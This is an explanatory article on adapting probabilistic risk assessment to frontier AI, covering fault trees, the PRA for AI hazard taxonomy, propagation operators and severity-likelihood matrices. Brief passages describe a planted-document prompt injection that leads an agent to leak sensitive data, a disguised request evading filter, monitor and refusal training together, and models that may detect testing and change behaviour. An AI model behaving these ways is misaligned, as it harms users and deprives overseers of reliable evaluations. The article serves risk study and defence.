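# Probabilistic risk assessment for frontier AI: what it captures and what it leaves out

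## How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for identifying the chains of events that could end in harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Engineers developed it for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where serious accidents are too rare to estimate their odds by counting them. Since 2025 researchers have been adapting it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Supporters want developers and regulators to state AI risk in numbers that other people can check. Critics think the numbers leave out the hazards that matter most. Much of the disagreement is about whether assessors find the important hazards and whether anyone can estimate the odds of a harm that has never happened.

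### Three questions and a set of triplets

The field still uses the definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what could go wrong, how probable that is, and how much damage would follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, adopted this definition, according to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016).

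Each answer to the three questions is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ). Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. Unlike a risk, it includes no likelihood. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is equally a hazard to a rowboat and to the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, but the people in the rowboat run a far greater risk. In their notation, a hazard is the set that defines risk with the probabilities removed, leaving only the pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ).

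People often shorten all this to "probability times consequence". Added up over the scenarios, that gives the expected loss, Σ pᵢxᵢ. Siu and colleagues point out that this usage is older than the triplets and usefully lets a regulator compare a single number with a numerical safety goal. But the sum discards the individual probabilities and consequences. Suppose plant A has a one in ten chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and plant B has a one in a million chance each year of an accident that kills a million. The expected loss is one death a year at both, so a regulator who saw only that figure could not tell the plants apart. Yet plant A's owners could learn from an accident about once a decade, whereas plant B would almost certainly (99.995%) run for fifty years without one.

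Kaplan and Garrick propose keeping the whole distribution. For each level of damage, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad and plots the results as a risk curve. Plant A's curve stays at 0.1 up to ten deaths, then drops to zero. Plant B's stays at one in a million up to a million deaths, and that long, low stretch is called the tail. Expected loss is the area under the curve, so a short, high curve can have the same expected loss as a long, low one.

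In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) later insisted that even a curve is not enough, and that risk is the *complete* set of triplets, or at least all the important ones. Kaplan and Garrick had already considered the objection that any list of scenarios is finite, while the real list is infinite and may include important scenarios nobody has thought of. They replied that every alternative course of action has an incomplete list too, so incompleteness alone cannot settle a choice between them. They also proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence in this case is that no such event has yet occurred.

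The second reply is useful because it forces somebody to write down a number, but it has limits. If the analyst starts with no preference among possible frequencies, then T years without an event justify 95% confidence that the frequency is below about 3/T a year. A thousand years of reactor operation without an event are therefore still consistent with a frequency of about three in a thousand a year. An event-free record also doesn't show how severe the unlisted event would be.

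### A small event tree and its fault tree

A PRA relies mainly on two kinds of diagram. An event tree traces an initial event forward to its possible outcomes, branching wherever a safeguard either works or fails. A fault tree traces one failure back to its causes.

Suppose that a pipe carrying cooling water to a reactor core breaks with a frequency of 0.001 per year of operation (all the numbers here are imaginary). Emergency pumps should then inject water, but they fail with probability 0.01. If they fail, the operators can connect a backup supply, and that attempt fails with probability 0.1. If the core overheats, the containment, the heavy shell around the reactor, has a 0.05 probability of failing to hold the radioactive material.

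| Emergency injection | Backup supply | Containment | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Core safe |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 | Core safe |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.00000095 | Core damage, little release |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00000005 | Core damage, large release |

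The analyst multiplies the numbers along each branch, then adds up the branches that share an outcome. The two core-damage rows add up to 0.000001 per year of operation, or once in a million years. Each row becomes a triplet once the analyst adds a measure of harm. A real assessment repeats this for every initiating event the analysts can identify, which produces thousands of sequences.

The 0.01 for the emergency pumps comes from a fault tree. An OR gate in the tree means that any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the failure, while an AND gate means that all of them must occur together.

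```
Emergency injection fails (about 0.01)
└─ OR
   ├─ Both pumps fail (0.0016)
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Pump A fails (0.04)
   │     └─ Pump B fails (0.04)
   ├─ Shared valve stays shut (0.0004)
   └─ Shared power supply fails (0.008)
```

If the pumps fail independently, their probabilities multiply at the AND gate: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. At the OR gate, the exact calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)(1 − 0.0004)(1 − 0.008), or 0.00998. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.01, which is close enough for numbers this small.

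The tree can help analysts decide which safeguard to add. A third pump would reduce the failure probability only from 0.01 to about 0.0085, because most of the risk comes from the power supply. A second, independent power supply would reduce it to about 0.002. Loss of the power supply is an example of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* notes that analysts look for such failures with particular care.

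Shared causes can also make the event tree wrong. The 0.1 for the backup supply is a conditional probability: the chance that the backup fails *given that* the emergency pumps have already failed. Suppose the analyst missed that the backup runs on the same power supply as the pumps. Power failures cause four-fifths of the pump failures, and each one also disables the backup. The conditional probability is then 0.82 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1), not 0.1. This makes core damage about eight times as likely as estimated, even though no component is less reliable than the analyst assumed.

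### What the probabilities mean

A figure such as 0.04 can be a frequency or a probability. Kaplan and Garrick define frequency as the outcome of repeated trials and probability as a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. To give probability a scale, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who is as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower assigns it a probability of 0.632, even if the event can happen only once. When there is too little data, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". The case for quantifying AI risk depends on some version of that claim.

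What an analyst does not know comes in three kinds:

- Chance variation (the technical term is aleatory uncertainty) is the scatter that remains even when the analyst knows the odds, such as how many times a pump will fail in its next hundred starts.
- Lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) concerns the odds themselves, such as the pump's true failure rate, and more evidence can reduce it.
- Deep uncertainty is a state in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, the causal model or the probabilities.

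PRA routinely expresses chance variation as a frequency and lack of knowledge as a probability distribution over that frequency. Siu and colleagues give the example of a reactor whose core damage frequency lies, with 90% probability, between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. With the skewed (lognormal) distribution they assume, the median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, which is higher than three-quarters of the distribution. They defend the mean as a useful input to decisions, partly because it responds to the upper end of the range. However, the mean alone does not show that the 90% interval spans a factor of 100.

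Deep uncertainty does not fit into this routine, because a distribution over frequencies requires an agreed list of scenarios and a model that connects them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that people dispute both the structure of the scenarios for catastrophic AI risks and the values of the key parameters.

### Why it worked for reactors

Siu and colleagues trace the framework for reactors to a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety. Farmer wanted analysts to consider the whole spectrum of accidents and their likelihoods, rather than sort accidents into "credible" and "incredible". The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive application of the framework. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gained prominence in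 spaceflight during the Apollo programme. NASA slides from 2016 use the same three questions and the same two kinds of tree.

Reactors suit the method partly because a plant can be divided, at least on paper, into pumps, valves, breakers and generators. An engineer can test each of them separately, and the wiring and piping diagrams show how their failures combine.

Another is that the parts have long operating records. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, compiled the records of American plants for the NRC. Between 2006 and 2020, motor-operated valves failed to open 190 times in 593,626 demands, or about once in 3,100. There is no comparable record for meltdowns. Siu and colleagues object to dividing the few that have occurred by the years of operation, because this treats all plants as interchangeable, when they differ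 in design and have changed a good deal in response to earlier accidents and analyses. The same assumption is approximately valid for individual components. A PRA therefore calculates the frequency of a major accident, which nobody can observe, from the many frequencies that people can observe.

A reactor also has clear boundaries, with a known purpose, a fixed site and a limited set of operating states. The NRC's three levels of assessment show why this matters. Level 1 estimates how often the core is damaged, Level 2 how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 the effects on health and the economy. Uncertainty is smallest at Level 1 and largest at Level 3, where the results depend on factors such as the wind. Many of the harms people fear from AI are Level 3 outcomes, because they occur in society, far from the system that contributed to them.

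### Where AI strains the method

An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that a neural network does not divide in this way, despite the efforts of interpretability researchers to work out what its internal components do. A developer can still draw a tree for the safeguards around a model, such as an input filter, a monitor and the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. But multiplying their failure rates assumes that they fail independently, and one cleverly disguised request might get past all three. This kind of common weakness is harder to find on a diagram than a shared power supply.

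Some researchers are trying to rate AI components anyway. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a Bayesian scheme that updates each component's risk rating as evidence about the system's behaviour comes in. One limitation it lists is that the ratings depend on the quality of the starting probabilities, and finding informative ones for complex real-world systems "remains an open research problem". Reactor analysts can estimate their starting probabilities from data on half a million valve openings.

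Unlike a valve, which either opens or stays shut, a frontier system can do different things depending on its context, how the user phrases the prompt and which tools are connected to it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give this as a reason why methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and they add that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the failure modes of their systems, while developers of general-purpose systems in open-ended environments cannot. The list of initiating events for these systems therefore has no natural end.

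Finally, the system keeps changing. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further for some purpose) or replace it with a new release, and either step can change how it behaves. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. These changes also make past records less useful. A valve made in 2006 is a reasonable guide to one made in 2020, but last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's, especially if the new model has new capabilities. Heavy use produces plenty of data on everyday errors but very little on catastrophes.

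Reactor assessments have also always had to include one component whose inner workings analysts can't inspect, the human operator. Analysts estimate the chance of human mistakes from training, procedures and the conditions they expect during an event, and they revise the whole model as experience accumulates. But an operator works in one control room with written procedures, and plants change slowly enough that past records stay relevant. An assessor of frontier AI can draw the same kinds of trees, but will have to estimate far more of the probabilities by judgement.

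Researchers and developers have drawn different conclusions from this. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the breadth of PRA but give up its precision, placing every risk in wide bands of likelihood and severity. Others, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), model single threats in detail, with a probability for every step. Some safety engineers prefer hazard analysis that looks for unsafe decisions and interactions without assigning probabilities. Advocates of decision-making under deep uncertainty look for choices that would work acceptably across many possible futures. They do so because risk assessment can mislead without strong knowledge of outcomes and probabilities, a warning that *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* attributes to Stirling (2007). Many AI developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they have said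 they will require stronger safeguards.

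## Finding AI hazards and tracing them to social harm

A reactor analyst usually begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe. An assessor of frontier AI could begin with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), a round of fine-tuning or a sudden jump in ability. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives all three as examples. But no one can list every such event for a general-purpose system, so Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, begins with the system instead. The assessor goes through what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and asks how each might lead to harm.

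The framework comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). CARMA's *Managing the Risks of Transformative AI* describes the centre as a research and policy think tank and a project of a US non-profit.

### The case for breadth

An assessor with limited time usually has to choose between studying a few threats closely and studying many roughly. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

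Suppose a team has estimated that a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe through biological misuse by between 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points (the numbers here are imaginary). Nobody has yet studied what might happen if most banks let the same model manage their trading, where the chance of an equally bad outcome could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%. The team could spend another month refining the biology estimate, which is already precise, but a month on banking could change which risk it worries about, even if it found only that the chance was probably above 2%. Kaplan's demand for a complete set of scenarios is another reason to study the neglected hazard.

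The argument depends on assessors being able to recognise the right question. A broad assessment produces mediocre answers to many questions, some of which will be a waste of time.

Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that developers' current tests cannot show that a system is safe. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, an evaluation probes a system for a dangerous ability, and a red team attacks a system to make it misbehave. Each gives only a lower bound on what the system can do. If a red team gets a model to write working malware, the model can do at least that, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers lacked the time, skill or right prompt. Wisakanto and colleagues think under-elicitation, the failure to bring out abilities a model has, is "likely to be the norm rather than the exception". More capable models may also detect that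 they are being tested and change their behavior.

A better score on a safety benchmark often reflects a more capable model rather than a safer one, and new benchmarks can stop being informative within months because models reach human level on them. The authors also criticize safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever writes a safety case has a reason to define that use narrowly, and risks outside the definition are then overlooked.

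The point about lower bounds is correct, but it also applies to PRA for AI. An assessor using the framework may give a pathway a low likelihood when evidence, much of which will come from evaluations, shows that the system lacks an ability the pathway needs. The assessor has to write down the step from "our testers failed" to "the system cannot do it", though, along with the assumptions behind it, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

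Positive test results go into the assessment in the same way. If a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, the assessor records this as partial evidence for one step of a misuse pathway, then considers how closely the test conditions resemble the situation being assessed. The 30% is a lower bound, because a more skilled attacker might do better.

Wisakanto and colleagues rated nine assessment methods on nine criteria. They gave PRA the top mark on seven, and it was the only method to get the top mark for coverage of threats to society. In PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, they therefore call PRA the most balanced method. But they chose the criteria and gave the marks themselves. They also gave PRA the lowest possible mark for enforcing objectivity.

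### The taxonomy

The assessor works from a taxonomy with four categories:

- Capabilities are the things a system is able to do, such as deduce, plan, use software tools or pursue a goal over a long period.
- Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in cybersecurity, biology or human psychology.
- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, including its tools, its speed and the rules about who can use it.
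- Impact domains are the places where harm occurs: in individual lives, in society or in the biosphere.

The first three categories describe the system, and the last describes what it could damage. Each divides into smaller parts over five levels, numbered 0 to 4. The example here starts from phishing, a technique in ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking methods. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that assessors take an entry like this and work out what an AI version would look like.

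| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aspect category | Domain knowledge |
| 1 | Aspect group | High-risk knowledge domain |
| 2 | Aspect | Social sciences |
| 3 | Hazard cluster | Psychology and cognitive science |
| 4 | Hazard | AI-written phishing messages tailored to each victim |

The top three levels are fixed and contain four categories, ten groups and 61 aspects, of which 32 are capabilities, five are fields of knowledge, six are affordances and 18 are impact domains. The team derived them from general principles about how any agent perceives its surroundings, processes information and acts, so that the headings would not depend on today's technology. The aspects vary in breadth. "Semantic knowledge" and "descriptive knowledge" are separate aspects, while a single aspect covers knowledge of pathogens, ecology and the rest of the life and environmental sciences.

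Assessors themselves have to fill in much of the bottom two levels, which contain the actual hazards. In February 2026, PRA for AI's web page *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* still listed only the top three levels, with examples of clusters and hazards promised for later. The team also had not yet published its full paper on the taxonomy when it released the framework.

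An assessor could instead work through an existing list. The largest source the team recommends is the database in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which was compiled from 74 earlier frameworks and now holds 1,725 risks. Jackson and colleagues note that many of its entries overlap. It also contains only risks that somebody has already written about. A top-down taxonomy, by contrast, can have an empty category, which gives the assessor a reason to look for risks there, though whether they find any depends on what they know.

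### Searching for hazards under each heading

Wisakanto and colleagues offer three ways to search for hazards. One is bottleneck analysis, in which the assessor picks one aspect, holds the others fixed, and imagines the chosen one at the highest level plausible for the system. The assessor then notes the level at which some new harm becomes possible. The idea is that a harm may depend on several aspects at once, so if a system falls short in only one, a modest improvement there can make the harm possible.

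One of their examples is "integrative cognitive orchestration", which they class as a form of reasoning. The assessor would ask how much of it a system needs before it can deceive strategically, even if nothing else about the system improves. Another example applies the method to society. If people's shared ways of working out what is true weaken, existing models could exploit the weakness on a large scale. The risk would then rise without any change to the models, so testing the models alone would miss the increase.

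The workbook that accompanies the framework describes nine levels for each capability to help assessors rate a system. On the scale for how richly a system models the world, a system at level 3 can predict the direct consequences of its own outputs, and one at level 6 can model the plans of other agents. A tester could check for both abilities. Level 8 involves "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it is hard to see how a tester could show that a system had reached it.

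The assessor also considers harms caused by incompetence, where the system fails at something people wanted it to do, separately from harms caused by competence, where it succeeds at something they did not want. The reactor example in the previous section contained only failures, because a pump that works properly is not a hazard, but a model can be a hazard because it is very good at persuading people.

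The workbook gives examples of harm from competence and harm from incompetence at every level of severity. A small harm from competence would be a new kind of scam, discovered by combining knowledge from different fields, that thieves use a handful of times to steal about $20 million. A much larger harm from incompetence would occur if a system that helps run a financial market or a nuclear plant made a disastrous decision because it misunderstood cause and effect. Ordinary measures such as accuracy detect many failures of incompetence. Harm from competence is harder to test for, because the tester must first think of the unwanted thing the system might do well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms.

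A system that plans well but understands side effects poorly may carry out an unsafe plan skillfully. A developer who tested planning and safety knowledge separately might see a strength and a minor weakness, and miss the hazard they create together.

In the third search, the assessor looks for combinations of this sort by taking aspects two at a time. For each pair, the assessor considers whether the two together open a pathway that neither opens alone, make an existing risk larger, or change its nature. The number of pairs grows quickly, since ten groups form 45 pairs and 61 aspects form 1,830.

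For combinations of three or more, of which there are 35,990 triples alone, Wisakanto and colleagues do not attempt an exhaustive search and instead advise assessors to catalogue threats that are already known or that they can think of. This is sensible, but a good deal of what people worry about involves such combinations. The paper's example of a dangerous combination has three parts: advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. The systematic search might find it through one of its pairs, but this is not guaranteed.

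### From a planted document to a privacy breach

A hazard becomes a risk pathway once the assessor traces it to a harm. The framework divides each pathway into six elements, which Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate with an AI agent that searches a document store before it answers. The agent can add outside documents to the store on its own, and an attacker exploits this.

| Element | In the example |
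|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent manages its own data, including documents from outside |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker can plant a document containing false data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The agent processes the document and adds it to the store |
| Propagation | During a routine query the agent retrieves the document and acts on it |
| Hazard next to the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to an unauthorised person |
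| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality |

Setting out the pathway like this shows several places to interrupt it. The developer could restrict who can add documents, stop the agent from treating retrieved text as instructions, or require a person to approve messages that leave the organisation. The assessor can also break a hard question, such as how likely a privacy breach is, into smaller ones, such as how often the agent obeys a planted instruction, which a red team can test.

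Forward chaining works from the agent's abilities towards the harm, as in an event tree, while backward chaining starts from the harm, as in a fault tree. The authors' example of backward chaining starts from mass manipulation of a society. This would require advanced psychological modelling, which in turn would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

The two methods can find different things in the same case. An assessor who starts from the privacy breach would look for other things that could make the agent send confidential files to an outsider, such as a stolen password, an employee who abuses their access, or a mistake about who the recipient is. None of these requires the agent to manage its own data, so an assessor who only worked forwards from that ability would miss them. But backward chaining can only start from a harm that somebody has thought of.

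Wisakanto and colleagues think assessment is hardest at the two ends of the chain, inside the model and out in society. They find the middle, where a system interacts with its immediate surroundings, easier to interpret. The planted document example falls mostly in the middle. Its pathway begins with a known feature of the software and ends when the data reaches the wrong person, so it barely tests how well the framework assesses harm that spreads.

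### How harm spreads

The framework has 26 propagation operators, grouped into seven categories. Each operator is a named mechanism by which a risk spreads, grows or changes between steps of a pathway. An assessor can apply an operator to a pathway to produce a variant, or look for operators that several pathways share.

The paper's main example is a system that helps doctors make diagnoses but is less accurate for one group of patients, a mechanism called *skew*. The errors build up as more people use the system (*accrual*). Other providers adopt similar models, so the same group does worse everywhere (*correlation*), and medical practice adapts to rely on the systems (*entrainment*). Eventually, the errors affect public health.

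A test at one hospital might miss this. Suppose the system misses one extra case of a disease for every thousand patients in the group. A hospital that sees a thousand of these patients a year would have one more missed case, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary error, but 500 such hospitals would have 500 more a year. Correlation also weakens the second opinion, a safeguard that patients count on. Two independent systems that each miss 10% of cases will both miss the same case 1% of the time, but if the two hospitals use the same model, the figure could be close to 10%. This is a common-cause failure, like the one caused by the shared power supply discussed earlier.

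The authors use "accrual" in two senses. In the diagnosis example, it means small harms adding up to a large one, which their list of operators calls *accumulation*. In that list, accrual means that an event which is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over a longer period. The difference affects the estimate, because accumulation makes the harm larger, as with the 500 missed cases, while accrual as defined in the list makes it more probable. For example, an event with a 0.1% chance each month has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%, of happening at least once in five years.

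Wisakanto and colleagues make the rigour of the analysis depend on the evidence available for each step. If suitable data or a validated model exists, such as a simulation of a network or an economy, the assessor can estimate the effect directly. For most steps in society, they expect assessors to use structured expert judgement, supported by historical comparisons and indirect measures. For the most novel steps, the assessor describes the causal links without giving a number.

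In the diagnosis example, a hospital can measure skew by comparing error rates between groups of patients whose true condition it later learns. Correlation is measurable too, if providers disclose which models they use and let someone run the same cases through them. Accrual is easy to calculate from the monthly rate, once that is known. Entrainment is much harder to measure, since it depends on how thousands of doctors change their habits over years, and the more they rely on the system, the fewer independent diagnoses there are to check it against. Epidemiologists can model the effect on public health, but they would first need a figure for entrainment. Estimates for operators such as *misalignment* (a mismatch between a system's goals and those of its users or society) or *political effect* rest almost wholly on judgement.

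Unlike an AND gate in a fault tree, a propagation operator has no rule for combining the numbers that enter it. It is closer to a prompt that reminds the assessor to consider a mechanism. Some of the 26 operators, such as *malfunction* and *targeted misuse*, are causes of harm more than ways for it to spread, and others, such as *economic effect*, are outcomes. The list is still useful because an assessor who has never thought about entrainment will not estimate it. But an expert still has to estimate the step from a biased tool to a public health problem, and that step determines how large the harm is.

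Operators are also optional. The framework has eleven protocols of differing depth, and the one the team recommends for a standard assessment includes the analysis of pairs but not the operators. An organisation that followed this advice would consider harm to society under the impact domains, without working through the list of ways harm can cascade.

### Conceded limits and record of use

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge many limits of their method, including that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples they are given and overlook risks that are unconventional or hard to imagine. This is a particular concern because the framework supplies so many examples. To counter it, they have assessors add hazards of their own, but the examples will influence those too.

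It is also hard to know when to stop searching for hazards. The authors say that how much searching is enough under a heading depends on the aspect, the context and the information available, and they require assessors to record why they moved on. A reader of the finished assessment can therefore see that the team considered all 61 aspects, but cannot tell what share of the important hazards it found. The authors accept that no current method, including theirs, can fully deal with unknown unknowns, the risks that people neither know about nor understand.

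The deeper protocols need a lot of time from specialists in several fields, which the authors say may rule them out for urgent decisions or small organisations. Companies that keep their models closed also may not let outsiders see the architecture, training methods or test data, or examine the model's internal workings. The developer's own staff have the best access, but the authors warn that badly aligned incentives could seriously degrade the results. They criticise audits for the same problem, which their framework does not remove.

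They expect the estimates to be imprecise and perhaps not fully reproducible, especially for unprecedented events. They also say that assessors need better ways to model failures shared by several AI systems, since most current methods look at one system at a time. Assessors can use the framework's correlation operator to identify this problem, but they have no established way to calculate its effect.

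The team revised the framework after experts in risk assessment and high-risk industries reviewed it. The reviewers liked how it divides complex scenarios into steps, records uncertainty in writing and uses chaining in both directions. They asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand and for more guidance on particular aspects. These are opinions about the design. Testing whether the method works would require two teams to assess the same system separately and compare the hazards they found, and Wisakanto and colleagues report no such trial.

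The workbook is a spreadsheet, first released in October 2024 and updated to version 0.9.1-alpha that November. In 2025 its authors said it was in initial user testing. Its page on the PRA for AI site gives June 2025 as the expected date of the next version and lists a detailed case study of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) among the planned updates. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an assessment of a real AI system made with the framework. Jackson and colleagues call the framework "a robust and defensible PRA method for AI", but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, and their paper gives no results from its use.

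Assessors have published results for real models under other frameworks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab reported that it could not rule out a "yellow zone" rating, the middle of three, for most of the models it tested for biological and chemical risks. It added that it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to say more.

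## Scoring severity and likelihood in a risk matrix

After tracing a pathway from an AI system to a harm, an assessor judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. PRA for AI combines these judgements with a risk matrix, a table that has likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Severity runs from 1 to 6 and likelihood from 0 to 8, and each pair has a risk level between 0 and 9. Oil companies, armed forces and governments use similar tables. Risk analysts have criticised such tables for about two decades, and some of the criticisms apply here.

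### Six levels of severity

To choose a severity level, the assessor estimates the size of the harm and finds the matching row in a table. Three of the scales are numerical. The figures below are the minimums for each level.

| Level | Name | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
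| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | A third world war |

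Wisakanto and colleagues began with the deaths and converted them into the other scales. The death figures come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on). If F(k) is the kth number in the sequence, the top of level n is

F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Since F(8) is 21, level 1 ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714, level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270, and level 5 at 503 million. The paper rounds these figures. The formula would put the top of level 6 at 117 billion deaths, far more than the world's population, so that level has no upper limit in practice.

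Each level is wider than the one before because the multiplier keeps growing. Level 1 covers a twentyfold range of deaths, and level 5 covers a range of more than 140-fold. The authors say that the growing multiplier reflects how harm from AI can cascade through society, and that they chose the starting point to give practical levels. Many other sequences would have met both aims. The widening levels make the scale coarse for some of the harms people fear most. A disaster that killed 4 million people and one that killed 400 million would both be level 5.

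The other scales use words. One describes economic damage, from the temporary disruption of an industry to the collapse of the world economy. Three more cover politics between states, the environment and social order:

| Level | Geopolitics | Environment | Social order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dispute leads to small trade sanctions | A chemical spill affects a local water supply | Large protests disrupt the economy |
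| 2 | Border skirmishes | A major oil spill in sensitive waters | Riots in several cities |
| 3 | A regional conflict becomes a limited war | An industrial accident with widespread effects | Widespread rioting, or martial law |
| 4 | Major powers fight in a strategic region | Ice sheets collapse rapidly | Collapse of one large state, or several badly destabilised |
| 5 | A large invasion or conventional war | Climate change passes a runaway tipping point | Order breaks down in dozens of countries |
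| 6 | Nuclear war between major nuclear powers | Ecosystems collapse worldwide | Civilisation collapses in most places |

Placing these harms on the same rows sets exchange rates between them. At most levels, one death counts the same as $10 million of damage, or as about 300 people out of work for a year or more, which values each lost job at roughly $33,000. Any ranking of unlike harms needs such exchange rates, and a scale that counted only deaths would give no weight to mass unemployment. Many people would reject some of the equivalences, such as the one between Brexit and the Iraq War, but because Wisakanto and colleagues published them, critics can propose different ones.

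An assessor who reads the table one scale at a time, without using the rates to add up the harms, can score an accident too low. Suppose an accident kills 15 people, causes $150 million of damage and puts 5,000 people out of work for a year. It is level 1 on each scale, but the three harms total about $467 million at the table's rates, which is level 2.

Some entries also look like mistakes. At $10 million a death, level 4 should begin at $400 billion of damage, so the $40 billion in the table has probably lost a zero. Hurricane Katrina supports this reading, since it did well over $40 billion of damage and the table gives it as an example of level 3. The figure of 15,000 people out of work at level 5 is lower than the figure for level 3, when the usual rate would make it about a billion. Taken literally, a large company's lay-offs could count as a harm on the scale of the Second World War.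 (The top money figure breaks the rate too, but 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to $5,000 trillion, several times the world's wealth.)

An assessor using PRA for AI can score many small harms as one large one, which some other scales do not allow. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents one at a time, in 13 categories of harm with five levels each, so it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. In the earlier example of a diagnostic system that caused one extra missed case at each of 500 hospitals, the assessor could treat the missed cases as a single scenario. If a fifth of them were fatal, the scenario would involve 100 deaths and score level 2, although no hospital would have seen more than one death.

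### Nine levels of likelihood

The likelihood level is the chance that harm of the chosen severity occurs within the period the assessment covers, such as one or five years. The table below gives each band and the risk level for each pair of severity and likelihood levels.

| Likelihood level | Chance during the period | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
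|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
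| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | Less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The likelihood bands go down by a factor of ten until level 1, which stops at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 starts at 1 in a trillion, so no level covers the range between them. This gap makes a large difference for the worst harms. If an assessor puts the chance of 500 million deaths at 1 in a billion, the risk level is 6 if they choose likelihood level 1 and 0 if they choose likelihood level 0.

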